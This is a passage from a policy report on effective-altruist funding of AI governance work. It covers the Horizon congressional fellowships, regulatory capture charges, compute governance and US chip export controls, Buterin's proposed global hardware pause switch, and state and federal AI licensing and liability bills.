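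No evidence shows that Alstott's proposal led to the senators' framework. Politico reported no draft or message showing that their staff had used his text. Blumenthal's office did have a Horizon fellow who had come straight from OpenAI, but the senator's spokesperson would not say whether the fellow was working on licensing. The senators could also have got the idea elsewhere, since Sam Altman had publicly urged Congress to license AI companies. The framework was only an outline for a law, so even a proven link would show influence only on a legislative proposal.

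This difficulty is common in advocacy, and Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt explained why in *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (Stanford Social Innovation Review, 2011). Political effort rarely leads predictably to results. A campaign may achieve nothing for years and then succeed because of a scandal or an election. Opponents also adapt, so a tactic that worked once may fail the next time. Many groups usually push for the same change, and each can claim the credit.

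Judging grants by counting the laws that pass can be badly misleading. Suppose a grant raises the chance that Congress adopts a rule from 20% to 25%. The rule still fails three times out of four, and the grant then looks wasted even though it may have been a very good use of money. If the rule passes, the grant looks successful, but there is an 80% chance that the rule would have passed without it (0.20 ÷ 0.25).

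Teles and Schmitt therefore advised funders to evaluate the advocates more than any single campaign. They recommended asking whether a group adapts well and whether people in politics take it seriously, and spreading money across many groups over a long period. They thought this required trained judgment that no formula could replace.

Coefficient's grants to Matheny fit this advice closely. The staff asked insiders about his reputation, funded him for several years at CSET, and funded him again at RAND. This method suits the problem, but funders find it easier to recognise good judgment in people who think as they do. A mistaken assumption shared by funders and grantees could survive many rounds of grants because no election or market result exposes it.

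Researchers could gather better evidence, at least on the fellowships, by comparing successive drafts of a bill or interviewing staff after they leave Congress. Comparing offices with and without fellows would be less useful, because an office that asks for an AI specialist probably already cares more about AI.

### The dispute over the Horizon fellows

Politico's article began a long argument about whether one donor had too much influence over the advice reaching Washington. By October 2023, Horizon fellows worked for all three senators leading the AI effort of then Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer. Others worked in the Defense, State and Homeland Security departments and on two important congressional committees. Horizon paid the salaries of its fellows on Capitol Hill, which a 1970 law allows. A week after Politico's article, *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*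 (Matsakis, 2023) reported that several new, well-funded AI policy groups had opened in the city, most of them linked to effective altruism.

Fortune (2023) described Coefficient as "covertly wielding influence", which goes too far, because the funder had published the first fellowship grant with the names of the fellows and their hosts, and Horizon listed fellows on its website. But a legislator who takes advice from a fellow may not have seen either. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, called for full disclosure of where the fellows came from. He thought paying them through Horizon looked like an attempt to mask their ties to Coefficient, effective altruism or AI companies.

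Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, went further, arguing that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has an interest, or draft laws that might benefit its backers. Coefficient had said in its description of the programme that fellows would help with "drafting legislation" and educate members of Congress.

Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and director, replied that the fellowship did not pursue particular policies, choose fellows for their beliefs about AI risk or direct them to particular offices. Mike Levine, Coefficient's spokesman, said that Coefficient had played no active part in selecting or placing fellows. A Coefficient document last updated in August 2022 slightly complicates these answers, because it said that the programme would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks. But it also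 said that the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview, so it is poor evidence of a political test.

The host offices said their own staff were in charge. Heinrich's spokesperson said senior aides always supervised his fellow. Senator Todd Young's office said its fellow specialised in biosecurity and had little to do with AI, and an aide at the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked mostly on the CHIPS and Science Act. The offices have an obvious interest in playing down outside influence. Still, the public evidence shows that the fellows had access but does not connect any of them to a specific provision of a bill.

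Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Coefficient, but tax records give a partial answer. Granted AI, a grants database, lists $11.8 million from Good Ventures in 2023, out of about $12 million that Horizon received from private foundations. For 2024, Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $7.5 million from National Philanthropic Trust, with the stated purpose "health", and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable. Both organizations manage donor-advised funds, so the records do not identify the people who gave the money.

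More donors have since joined Coefficient. In an interview with Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, Tuna said that the organisation had directed more than $200 million from donors other than her and Moskovitz in 2025. That was roughly a fifth of its giving across all causes, judging by *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026). This money makes Coefficient less dependent on one fortune, but it does less to broaden the range of opinion behind the grants, because many of those donors still rely on the advice of the same staff.

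Critics quoted by Politico also objected to the subject of the advice. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that lawmakers who worried about extinction would neglect bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had co-written a White House blueprint on AI rights, thought Congress would have only "one shot" at AI before losing interest. RAND's spokesman replied that analysts can discuss catastrophic risks and other effects of AI at the same time.

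Coefficient clearly favored work on catastrophic risks, since its call for proposals excluded most other work. The harm Raji predicted is harder to establish, because it would require evidence that a law on bias or privacy failed because these advisers had drawn attention away from it. American technology bills often fail for other reasons. Civil rights campaigners were also active in Washington that autumn, though Raji described them as outgunned.

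### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when rules meant to protect the public end up serving the industry. Raji warned of a version of this in 2023, arguing that only a few companies could cope with a licensing system and that it would entrench them. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in a post on X of using fear to capture its regulators. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that by September 2026 he was calling groups with links to effective altruism a "Doomer Industrial Complex". He thought the tougher rules they wanted could make the United States lose its lead.

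Coefficient had close ties to the companies. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. When Politico published its article, Luke Muehlhauser, who led Coefficient's grantmaking on AI governance, sat on Anthropic's board. Matheny had just joined the trust that Anthropic set up to help govern the company. Holden Karnofsky, a former chief executive of Coefficient, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

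Levine replied that the OpenAI grant had supported safety work and bought no shares, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from his investment back into philanthropy. These answers make personal greed an unlikely motive. Moskovitz still has some interest in Anthropic's value, because a higher value would give him more money to give away, which a funder can want for good reasons.

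The economic argument for capture rests on fixed costs. Suppose a licence costs $5 million in lawyers, tests and paperwork. That is 0.05% of the budget for a company that spends $10 billion a year, but 10% for a startup that spends $50 million. Levine argued that the rules would have the opposite effect because they would cover only frontier models, so companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic would bear costs that small companies with less dangerous systems would avoid.

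Which of them is right depends on the competitor. A startup that builds only smaller models gains from an exemption. One that hopes to overtake OpenAI would lose the exemption just as it became a serious rival, and would have to pay for the licence from a much smaller budget than OpenAI's. Frontier rules could therefore help small companies in general and still protect the leaders from the few that might replace them, even if nobody intended this.

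Later accusations concern intentions. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, reported that allies of Anthropic back organisations that warn about AI. Wang (2026), in *INVESTIGATION*, an article in the student-run Stanford Review, alleged a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a government-ordered slowdown. Readers can check many of the funding links in public grant lists. Those lists are much weaker evidence of a joint plan than of shared funding, because people who already agree tend to apply to the same funders and issue similar warnings.

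The accusers have motives too. The Trump administration opposed new AI rules, and in September 2026 the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) described such attacks as a way to discredit public worry about AI before it led to legislation. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now denies any link with the movement.

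Some critics who want AI stopped also distrust these ties. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argued that the movement had grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. Williams therefore doubted that the movement could hold the industry back, which was what Sacks feared it would do.

The licensing debate of 2023 is a small test of whether Coefficient's grantees just promoted what companies close to it wanted. Matheny recommended licences, as did Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, whose research Coefficient had also funded, and Altman wanted them too. But Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, the company with the closest ties to Coefficient, publicly opposed them because licensing "looks like picking winners".

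## Controls on AI chips and computing power

To license the training of powerful AI, a government has to know who is training it. Many researchers supported by effective-altruist funders think the best way to find out is to look at the hardware. They favour compute governance, which means steering AI development by controlling or monitoring the chips and data centres it needs. The United States already restricts exports of AI chips, mainly to keep them from China. Buterin distrusts central control, but he has proposed a switch that could turn off most of the world's AI chips at once.

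### The case for controlling chips

AI developers need data, algorithms and computing power. Data and algorithms are files, which anyone who has them can copy, but chips are physical objects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that four properties make chips easier to govern than data or algorithms.

Chips are detectable because frontier models need so many of them. If a training run takes 10^26 arithmetic operations, a single chip that completes 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would need almost 8,000 years, so a developer who wants to finish in 100 days needs about 29,000 chips. At 1.5 kilowatts each, including cooling, they would draw more than 40 megawatts. That is about as much as a town uses and is hard to hide from the power company.

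AI chips are also excludable, since a seller can refuse to deliver a chip and each chip can be in only one place at a time. They are quantifiable, because an inspector can count them and multiply by their speed. Nobody has a comparable measure for the quality of an algorithm. The supply chain is concentrated, with a few companies dominating chip design, manufacturing, and the lithography machines that print the circuits. A regulator with power over those companies can regulate almost every advanced chip.

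Controls on computing power work less well once training is over. The finished model is a file that a thief can copy or the developer can publish, and running one copy takes far fewer chips than training did. Sastry and colleagues also concede that small specialised models, including some military ones, could be dangerous without much computing power. The argument for controls is therefore strongest when applied to companies that train frontier models from scratch.

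The donors behind this research are only partly known. The paper's title page lists the authors' employers but no funder. Five of the 19 authors worked at OpenAI, and four at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group that Coefficient Giving has supported. The paper also cites a 2020 report on AI chips by Saif Khan and Alexander Mann of CSET, which Coefficient was funding at the time.

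OpenAI had a part in the paper, but the authors disagreed about which controls would be desirable, and the paper warns that badly designed ones could concentrate power. This counts against seeing it as another case of a company helping to design its own regulation. The paper cannot have inspired the American export controls, which began in October 2022, more than a year before it appeared. Earlier work at places like CSET may have influenced them, though that would be as hard to show as it was for the licensing proposals of 2023.

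### From counting chips to switching them off

The mildest tool is a reporting threshold. Before a training run, the developer estimates how many operations it will take. A common rule of thumb for language models is 6 × the number of parameters × the number of tokens (the word fragments the model learns from). Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens would therefore take about 10^26 operations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report runs above that level, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

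A dishonest developer could choose not to report a large training run. Sastry and colleagues therefore discuss an international registry of AI chips and reports from cloud companies, which rent out chips and know how many each customer uses. With a registry, officials could notice that a company owned 30,000 chips but had never declared a large run.

A threshold also becomes outdated as training gets cheaper. Buterin criticised the training-cost thresholds in SB 1047, a Californian bill, for this reason. He pointed to a strong model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained for only $6 million. Developers were also starting to use more of their computing power to run models than to train them, and a training threshold does not count the power used to run them.

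Export controls go further because they restrict who can have the chips. A seller needs a licence to ship certain chips to certain countries or companies, and officials can refuse it. Governments can also direct computing power to beneficial uses, for instance by giving computing time to projects that make AI safer. This resembles the differential development that Buterin wants, except that officials choose the projects.

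Sellers cannot easily tell where a chip goes after the first delivery, so some legislators want location verification. In one method, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem nearer. The method fails if someone extracts the key and installs it in another device.

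The strongest tools are mechanisms inside the chip. Sastry and colleagues examine several. One is a physical limit on how chips communicate with each other. Customers could still use limited chips for ordinary work, but could not join thousands of them into a cluster for training a frontier model. Another is remote enforcement, in which a chip stops or slows down if its user breaks a rule. A third is multiparty control, in which a risky training run can start only if several parties approve.

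Whether this amounts to surveillance depends on what officials monitor. A registry entry for a warehouse holding 5,000 chips reveals little about any person, but a record of what those chips compute could expose private chatbot conversations or trade secrets. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small amounts of computing power and all hardware not meant for AI, developing methods that protect privacy, and using these controls only where it would be too late to act after harm occurs. They also want legal safeguards and regular reviews. These limits are sensible, but a later government could remove them and keep the tracking equipment.

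### The American controls

The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) says the American controls are meant to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can use for frontier models, for reasons of military and economic competition. This purpose differs from the donors' goal of preventing a catastrophe. If the danger is that a developer loses control of its own system, controls on exports to China don't stop American developers from taking that risk. Supporters can reply that a larger lead would give American companies time to be careful. This is true if the companies use the lead to work on safety, which the export rules don't require.

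Policy has also changed direction several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export advanced chips to much of the world and restricted exports of some model weights. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026 it loosened the controls on chip exports to China. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials stopped presuming they would refuse licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200 and began to judge applications case by case. Applicants had to certify that American customers had enough supply, among other conditions.

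The controls tightened again on 31 May, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, clarified a licence requirement dating from 2023. The requirement covers subsidiaries of Chinese companies wherever they operate (*BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026), so a Chinese company could not avoid it by having chips sent to its branch in another country.

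A Chinese laboratory could still rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia and train a model on them without importing any. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS (2026) announced a rule against such rentals on 15 November, and it took effect four days later. According to the announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the text.

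Under the rule, suppliers need a licence for advanced chips that they know will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster explains that the requirement also applies if a data centre takes on such customers later. Data centres that already serve them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Sellers now also need licences to send the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States.

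"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H200s. At the speed assumed earlier, 760 chips would take more than ten years to complete 10^26 operations. The limit is therefore far below what a laboratory needs to train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

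Several data centres count as one if they are networked to work as a whole. A Chinese company might therefore rent 700 chips in each of 20 unconnected data centres and stay under the limit in every one. This would be of little use for training, in which chips constantly exchange results, but it would work well for answering users' questions, because each question is a separate job.

Smuggling is a larger problem. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, that would be about a million chips. Part of the evidence is public trade data, in which China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan records exporting to China. Legal trade explains some of the gap, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records only their first destination.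 The category also includes ordinary servers. But the machines that reach China through Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, which fits AI servers much better than ordinary ones.

Nanos and colleagues work for SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells such data, and they keep many of their sources private, so the total is uncertain. There is less doubt that smuggling happens. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged it at a Senate hearing in December. Nanos and colleagues add that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

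Congress was considering three bills in early December that would close some of these gaps:

- The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. It also addresses remote access, and would give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad.
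- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make chips, including those of ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Allied countries would have 150 days to align their own controls.

Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relays a Politico report that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the bills on 3 December. According to Faisal, Scott's approval was the last one needed to attach them to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The bills were not yet law, and a similar measure was dropped from the defence bill in 2025 after Nvidia lobbied against it. Nvidia has meanwhile started requiring companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to install software that can track the chips for government audits. Chip tracking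 was one of the more speculative ideas in the policy literature a few years ago, so this is rapid progress, regardless of who deserves credit for it.

When legislators moved to add the three bills to the defence bill in July, China's government denounced them as a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. This matters to donors for two reasons. An international agreement on AI safety would need China's cooperation, which is harder to get while the United States is trying to hold back Chinese companies. The curbs also give China more reason to build its own supply chain, which would eventually end the concentration that makes chips governable. The MATCH Act might delay that by keeping the necessary machines out of China, but it would also make China more hostile.

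### The effect on Chinese laboratories

The best available evidence comes from *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026), which cites unnamed people on two Chinese companies. Moonshot AI usually releases a major model every six months and expects the interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly three trillion parameters, in November 2026. It missed that date and hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the new rule could delay the release until early 2027 or later.

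These are forecasts, since the rule was only a week old when the article appeared. The delays also have causes other than the chip controls. One source said that GLM-5.5 was late partly because OpenAI and Anthropic had become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. The companies' own defences would hinder distillation even without an export rule.

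In November, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design lets the model perform as well as ones with two to three trillion. A shortage of chips gives a laboratory a strong incentive to look for such efficiency gains, and others can then adopt the methods it publishes.

The rule has had quicker effects on the companies that own the chips. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, that data centres with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and that banks had suspended related loans. The hourly rent for one of Nvidia's newest chips, the B300, fell by 7% between the end of October and late November, according to the Business Times. Chinese customers leaving the market could explain the fall, but so could other changes in supply and demand. This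 evidence suggests that the rule is making it harder for Chinese laboratories to get chips, but it does not yet show how much less capable their models will be or whether the world is safer.

### Buterin's worldwide switch

In January 2025, Buterin proposed a last resort that would restrain all countries at once by cutting computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years. He would save it for a critical moment, such as when a nearly superintelligent AI starts acting in ways that could lead to catastrophe. He thinks the extra time could be extremely valuable, because a year of wartime effort may achieve as much as a hundred years of complacency.

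He mentions registering hardware and verifying its location as simpler ways to prepare for a pause. His more advanced version works like this:

1. Manufacturers add a trusted security chip to all new industrial AI hardware, but not to consumer devices.
2. Once a week, three major international bodies each sign a message that permits the hardware to run. At least one of them must have no military affiliation.
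3. The security chip checks for all three signatures. If they are valid, the hardware runs for another week. If even one is missing, it stops.
4. The message does not name any particular device, so the signatures that unlock one machine unlock every machine.

The three bodies could still secretly give their signatures to one favoured army and nobody else. To prevent this, Buterin suggests that the hardware could also demand proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public record that no single party can alter. This would be a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything more. Anyone could then copy the signatures, so the bodies could not authorise one user's hardware without authorising everyone's. The cut in computing power would be 90% to 99% rather than 100% because laptops, phones and other hardware outside the scheme would keep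 working.

Buterin prefers this to export controls mainly because it treats everybody equally. He describes the philosophy behind export controls as "we trust our side, but not the other side". He especially criticizes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wants the United States to win a decisive lead and then more or less force China to accept limits on its hardware. Buterin thinks this combines the dangers of a race with those of concentrated power. A law that orders companies to shut down can exempt the armed forces, but this is technically difficult with a signature that works for all devices.

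He also argues that developers would lose very little until somebody used the switch. Governments would not need to put spy chips in people's laptops or force small countries to take part, since the scheme would still work with a few per cent of computing power outside it. He thinks the public would resist any extension to consumer devices because having to go online for a signature every week would be so annoying. That is optimistic, because most phones and laptops already go online many times a day without their owners noticing.

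Someone who shares Buterin's distrust of central authority can still object that three organisations would have power over nearly all of the world's AI. Requiring all three signatures prevents any one organisation from keeping the machines running alone, but it also lets any one of them stop the machines, or threaten to, in order to get something it wants. A shutdown would affect hospitals and weather services that use industrial AI hardware as well as the laboratories, because the design has no way to exempt them.

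The system could also cause a shutdown by accident. If each of the three bodies fails to deliver its weekly signature one week in 1,000, the chance that all 156 signatures arrive in a year is 0.999 to the power of 156, or about 86%. That leaves about a 14% chance of an accidental shutdown each year. Signing a month ahead would prevent most of these shutdowns, but a deliberate pause would then take up to a month to begin.

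A government with its own chip factory could also get around the switch by ordering chips for its army without the security chip. Buterin wants random inspections to check compliance, but military bases are where inspectors are least likely to be let in. His scheme makes exemptions harder once the chips are in use. It still depends on governments agreeing about what their factories produce, and the export controls are making that kind of cooperation more difficult.

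Hardware already in use is another obstacle. If total AI computing power doubled every year and the older chips kept working, chips without the switch would make up half the total one year after the scheme began, 10% after 3.3 years and 1% after 6.6 years. A 90% cut would therefore be impossible for the first 3.3 years unless governments also ordered owners to turn off older machines, which would bring back the legal exemptions Buterin wants to avoid. He wrote the proposal for a world in which dangerous AI might be five years away, so manufacturers would have to start adding the switch almost immediately.

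### How soon better algorithms would offset a cut

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power, so any limit on chips weakens over time. If algorithms become three times more efficient each year, training that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^26 ÷ 3^3, or about 3.7 × 10^24, in three years. A reporting threshold that stayed at 10^26 would then miss new models as capable as the ones it was meant to cover.

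The same arithmetic applies to a pause. If computing power falls by a factor of *c* and efficiency grows by a factor of *g* each year, the efficiency gains offset the cut after log *c* ÷ log *g* years. If efficiency triples each year, the gains offset a tenfold cut after about 2.1 years and a hundredfold cut after about 4.2 years.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year. The margin of error for the halving time ran from five to 14 months, and progress may have sped up since 2023. The table shows how much the rate matters.

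| Growth in efficiency | Years to offset a tenfold cut | Years to offset a hundredfold cut |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3 times a year (halving every 5 months) | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 3 times a year (the assumed rate) | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 2.8 times a year (halving every 8 months) | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| 1.8 times a year (halving every 14 months) | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| 1.5 times a year (research slows down) | 5.7 | 11.4 |

Researchers test new algorithms by training models, so a cut in computing power would slow their work as well. The last row includes this effect, which the simple calculation leaves out. Nobody knows how large it is, and 1.5 is only an illustration. Researchers can still think of ideas and try them on small models, as Chinese laboratories have done with limited hardware.

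Over the two-year pause that Buterin has in mind, a cut at the upper end of his range would be much safer than one at the lower end. With efficiency tripling each year, a 90% cut would leave developers with the equivalent of 10% of their original computing power at the start and 90% at the end, while a 99% cut would leave them with 1% at the start and 9% at the end.

Ending the pause could itself be dangerous. If all the chips came back at once after two years of threefold annual gains, developers would suddenly have the equivalent of nine times their original computing power. The all-or-nothing design does not allow some machines to restart before others, but the three bodies could restore computing power gradually for everyone by signing for only one week in ten at first, then more often.

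Buterin expects a laptop to be able to do a supercomputer's work about five years later, which looks too pessimistic for training. If the computation needed fell threefold each year, a training run of 10^26 operations would still take about 4 × 10^23 after five years. A laptop that completed 10^13 useful operations a second would need around 1,300 years to do that, and one ten times faster would need 130. His estimate is more realistic for running an already trained model. Controls on industrial chips could therefore delay the training of new frontier models for longer than he suggests, but they would do much less to stop people from running a dangerous model they had already downloaded.

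## Licensing and liability bills, from SB 1047 to the FRONTIER Act

Chip controls restrain developers through their hardware. A law can also address developers directly, either by requiring a government permit before they build or release a powerful model, or by making them pay for harm the model causes. American legislators proposed both in 2023. The FRONTIER Act, the best-known federal bill of 2026, would instead license the auditors who examine AI companies, not the companies themselves, and would protect those auditors from most lawsuits.

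The framework that Senators Blumenthal and Hawley published in September 2023 would have required companies developing the most sophisticated models to get a license from an independent body, and would have let people harmed by a model sue its developer. Under licensing, an official has to predict harm before anything has gone wrong, and the developer has to wait for a decision. With liability alone, the developer can proceed at its own risk, and a court judges afterwards with evidence of what happened. Congress enacted neither proposal, and the debate moved to California.

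### SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In its final form, it covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train, as well as modified versions whose further training cost more than $10 million. Developers would not have needed a permit. Before training, they would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model against theft and make sure they could shut it down. Before release, they would have had to test whether it could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The bill would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm and required annual outside audits of developers' compliance from 2026.

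California's attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. If the violation caused death, injury or property damage, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for a later violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, those penalties would be $10 million and $30 million, which is little compared with the harm the bill was meant to prevent. The attorney general could also seek damages, so a serious accident might have cost the developer far more.

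In California, outside groups can sponsor a bill by proposing it and helping to draft and promote it. SB 1047 had three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security Action California, which campaigns on economic inequality. The Action Fund is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which received about $9 million in general support from Coefficient Giving in 2022 and 2023. This links a donor to a legislative text more directly than anything in the 2023 licensing debate, because a sponsor works on its bill openly. But the charity and its lobbying arm are separate organisations, and general support is not payment for any particular clause.

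Open-source developers feared that the bill would make it too risky to publish a model's weights, since anyone can remove the safeguards once the weights are public. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, warned that the bill would hurt academics and small companies that build on open models. Wiener responded with amendments that would limit the duty to shut a model down to copies the developer still controlled, and would make anyone who spent more than $10 million modifying a model responsible for the result.

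These changes did not fully answer the objection. Removing a model's refusals through further training can cost a few hundred dollars, so the company that published the model would still have had to take reasonable care to prevent harm from many altered versions. This hardly affected hobbyists, but it mattered to Meta, which published some of the most capable open models. Buterin rejected the claim that the bill threatened open source, because its thresholds exempted all but the most powerful models and probably exempted even Meta's Llama 3. He was right about the models of the time, since the largest Llama 3 model took about 4 × 10^25 operations to train, less than half the limit. But a successor could easily have crossed it.

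Other critics thought the law should regulate what people do with AI, not the models themselves. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and investor, compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb. The bill's supporters replied that it covered only enormous harms and that the leading companies had already promised to run similar tests. The fixed-cost argument behind the charge of regulatory capture was weaker against SB 1047 than against a general licence, because the bill placed no duties on startups below its thresholds.

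Both houses passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, although smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

Buterin made a related criticism, that the bill was "overfitted" to the technology of 2024. In statistics, an overfitted formula matches the existing data so closely that it fails on new data. He pointed to DeepSeek-V3, a $6 million model that cost about a seventeenth of the bill's cost threshold. The model would also have fallen below the computing threshold, at a thirtieth of the limit. It uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule of thumb for training compute gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

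The $6 million for DeepSeek-V3 covers only the final training run, not the research and failed experiments before it, but SB 1047 would have counted cost in much the same way. Starting in 2027, a state agency could have changed the bill's computing threshold, but the $100 million minimum would have stayed. Missing DeepSeek-V3 would not necessarily have been a failure, since a good model is not always dangerous. The criticism becomes more serious as cheap models reach the abilities the bill was meant to guard against.

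### The state laws that passed

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which drew on the advice of an expert group that Newsom had set up after the veto and that Li helped lead. Newsom signed it that September. The law requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers must also report serious incidents to the state, and the law protects employees who warn of danger. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of yearly revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. The law does not ban the release of risky models, require audits or an off-switch, or create special liability for harm.

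New York's RAISE Act became milder in a similar way. State Assembly member Alex Bores, whose later race for Congress attracted heavy spending by AI groups, wrote a version that would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after the legislature's leaders agreed to drop that ban and bring the text close to California's. Illinois has since passed SB 315. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

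Most of the leading companies had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so these laws mainly make existing promises enforceable. Companies can still decide how much risk to accept. SB 53 allows a company to be fined for breaking its own rules, but it is unlikely to be fined because those rules are weak.

### Buterin's case for liability

Buterin would accept some rules if dangerous AI were close, starting with liability. Legislators would not have to guess which models will be dangerous or how much they will cost to train, because liability applies to harm from any technology. He noted that libertarian-leaning economists often support liability for this reason. He also admitted that its largest gap is militaries, which nobody can effectively sue.

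Most of his argument concerns who should pay.

- **Users** decide what an AI is used for, so he thinks liability gives them the best incentives. A user who must pay for an agent's actions will prefer a tool that keeps checking what the user wants, and Buterin considers such tools much safer than systems that pursue goals alone. Liability on users also gives developers less reason to close their source code, check customers' identities or refuse to serve whole regions.
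- **Deployers** offer a model to users as a service. They usually have more money than users and can monitor or block dangerous requests. If people run an open-weight model on their own machines there may be no deployer to sue, but Buterin expects the most powerful models to be closed.
- **Developers** have the most influence over how a model is built. They have less control over what happens to an open-weight model after release, although somebody who wants it to do something forbidden may first have to retrain it.
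- **Owners of hijacked equipment** would pay if an AI took over their machines on its way to causing a catastrophe. Buterin calls this idea "very d/acc friendly" and has biological laboratories in mind as well as computers.

He describes liability for deployers and developers as a tax on control. People may build things they do not control, but if they keep control, they have to use part of it for purposes that society chooses. This makes publishing a model's weights more attractive, since a developer who gives up control has fewer duties. With a really dangerous model, this could be a perverse incentive, because releasing it irrevocably would reduce the developer's duties just when the public most needed somebody to be able to switch it off.

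Buterin considered the objection that users may be poor or anonymous. He replied that the average customer of an AI company is neither, so the company would still want to sell a product that doesn't get its customers sued. This works for ordinary accidents but not for a catastrophe, because the cost would exceed even the richest user's means.

Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a company worth $50 billion has a model with a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $5 billion a year, but the company can lose at most $50 billion, so its own expected loss is only $50 million a year. A safety measure that removed the risk for $500 million a year would prevent ten times its cost in expected damage, but the company would spend far more on it than it could expect to save. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard, argued in the 1980s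 that this is a reason to prefer safety regulation to liability when the possible harm exceeds the injurer's assets. Liability would also fail in the case of human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue.

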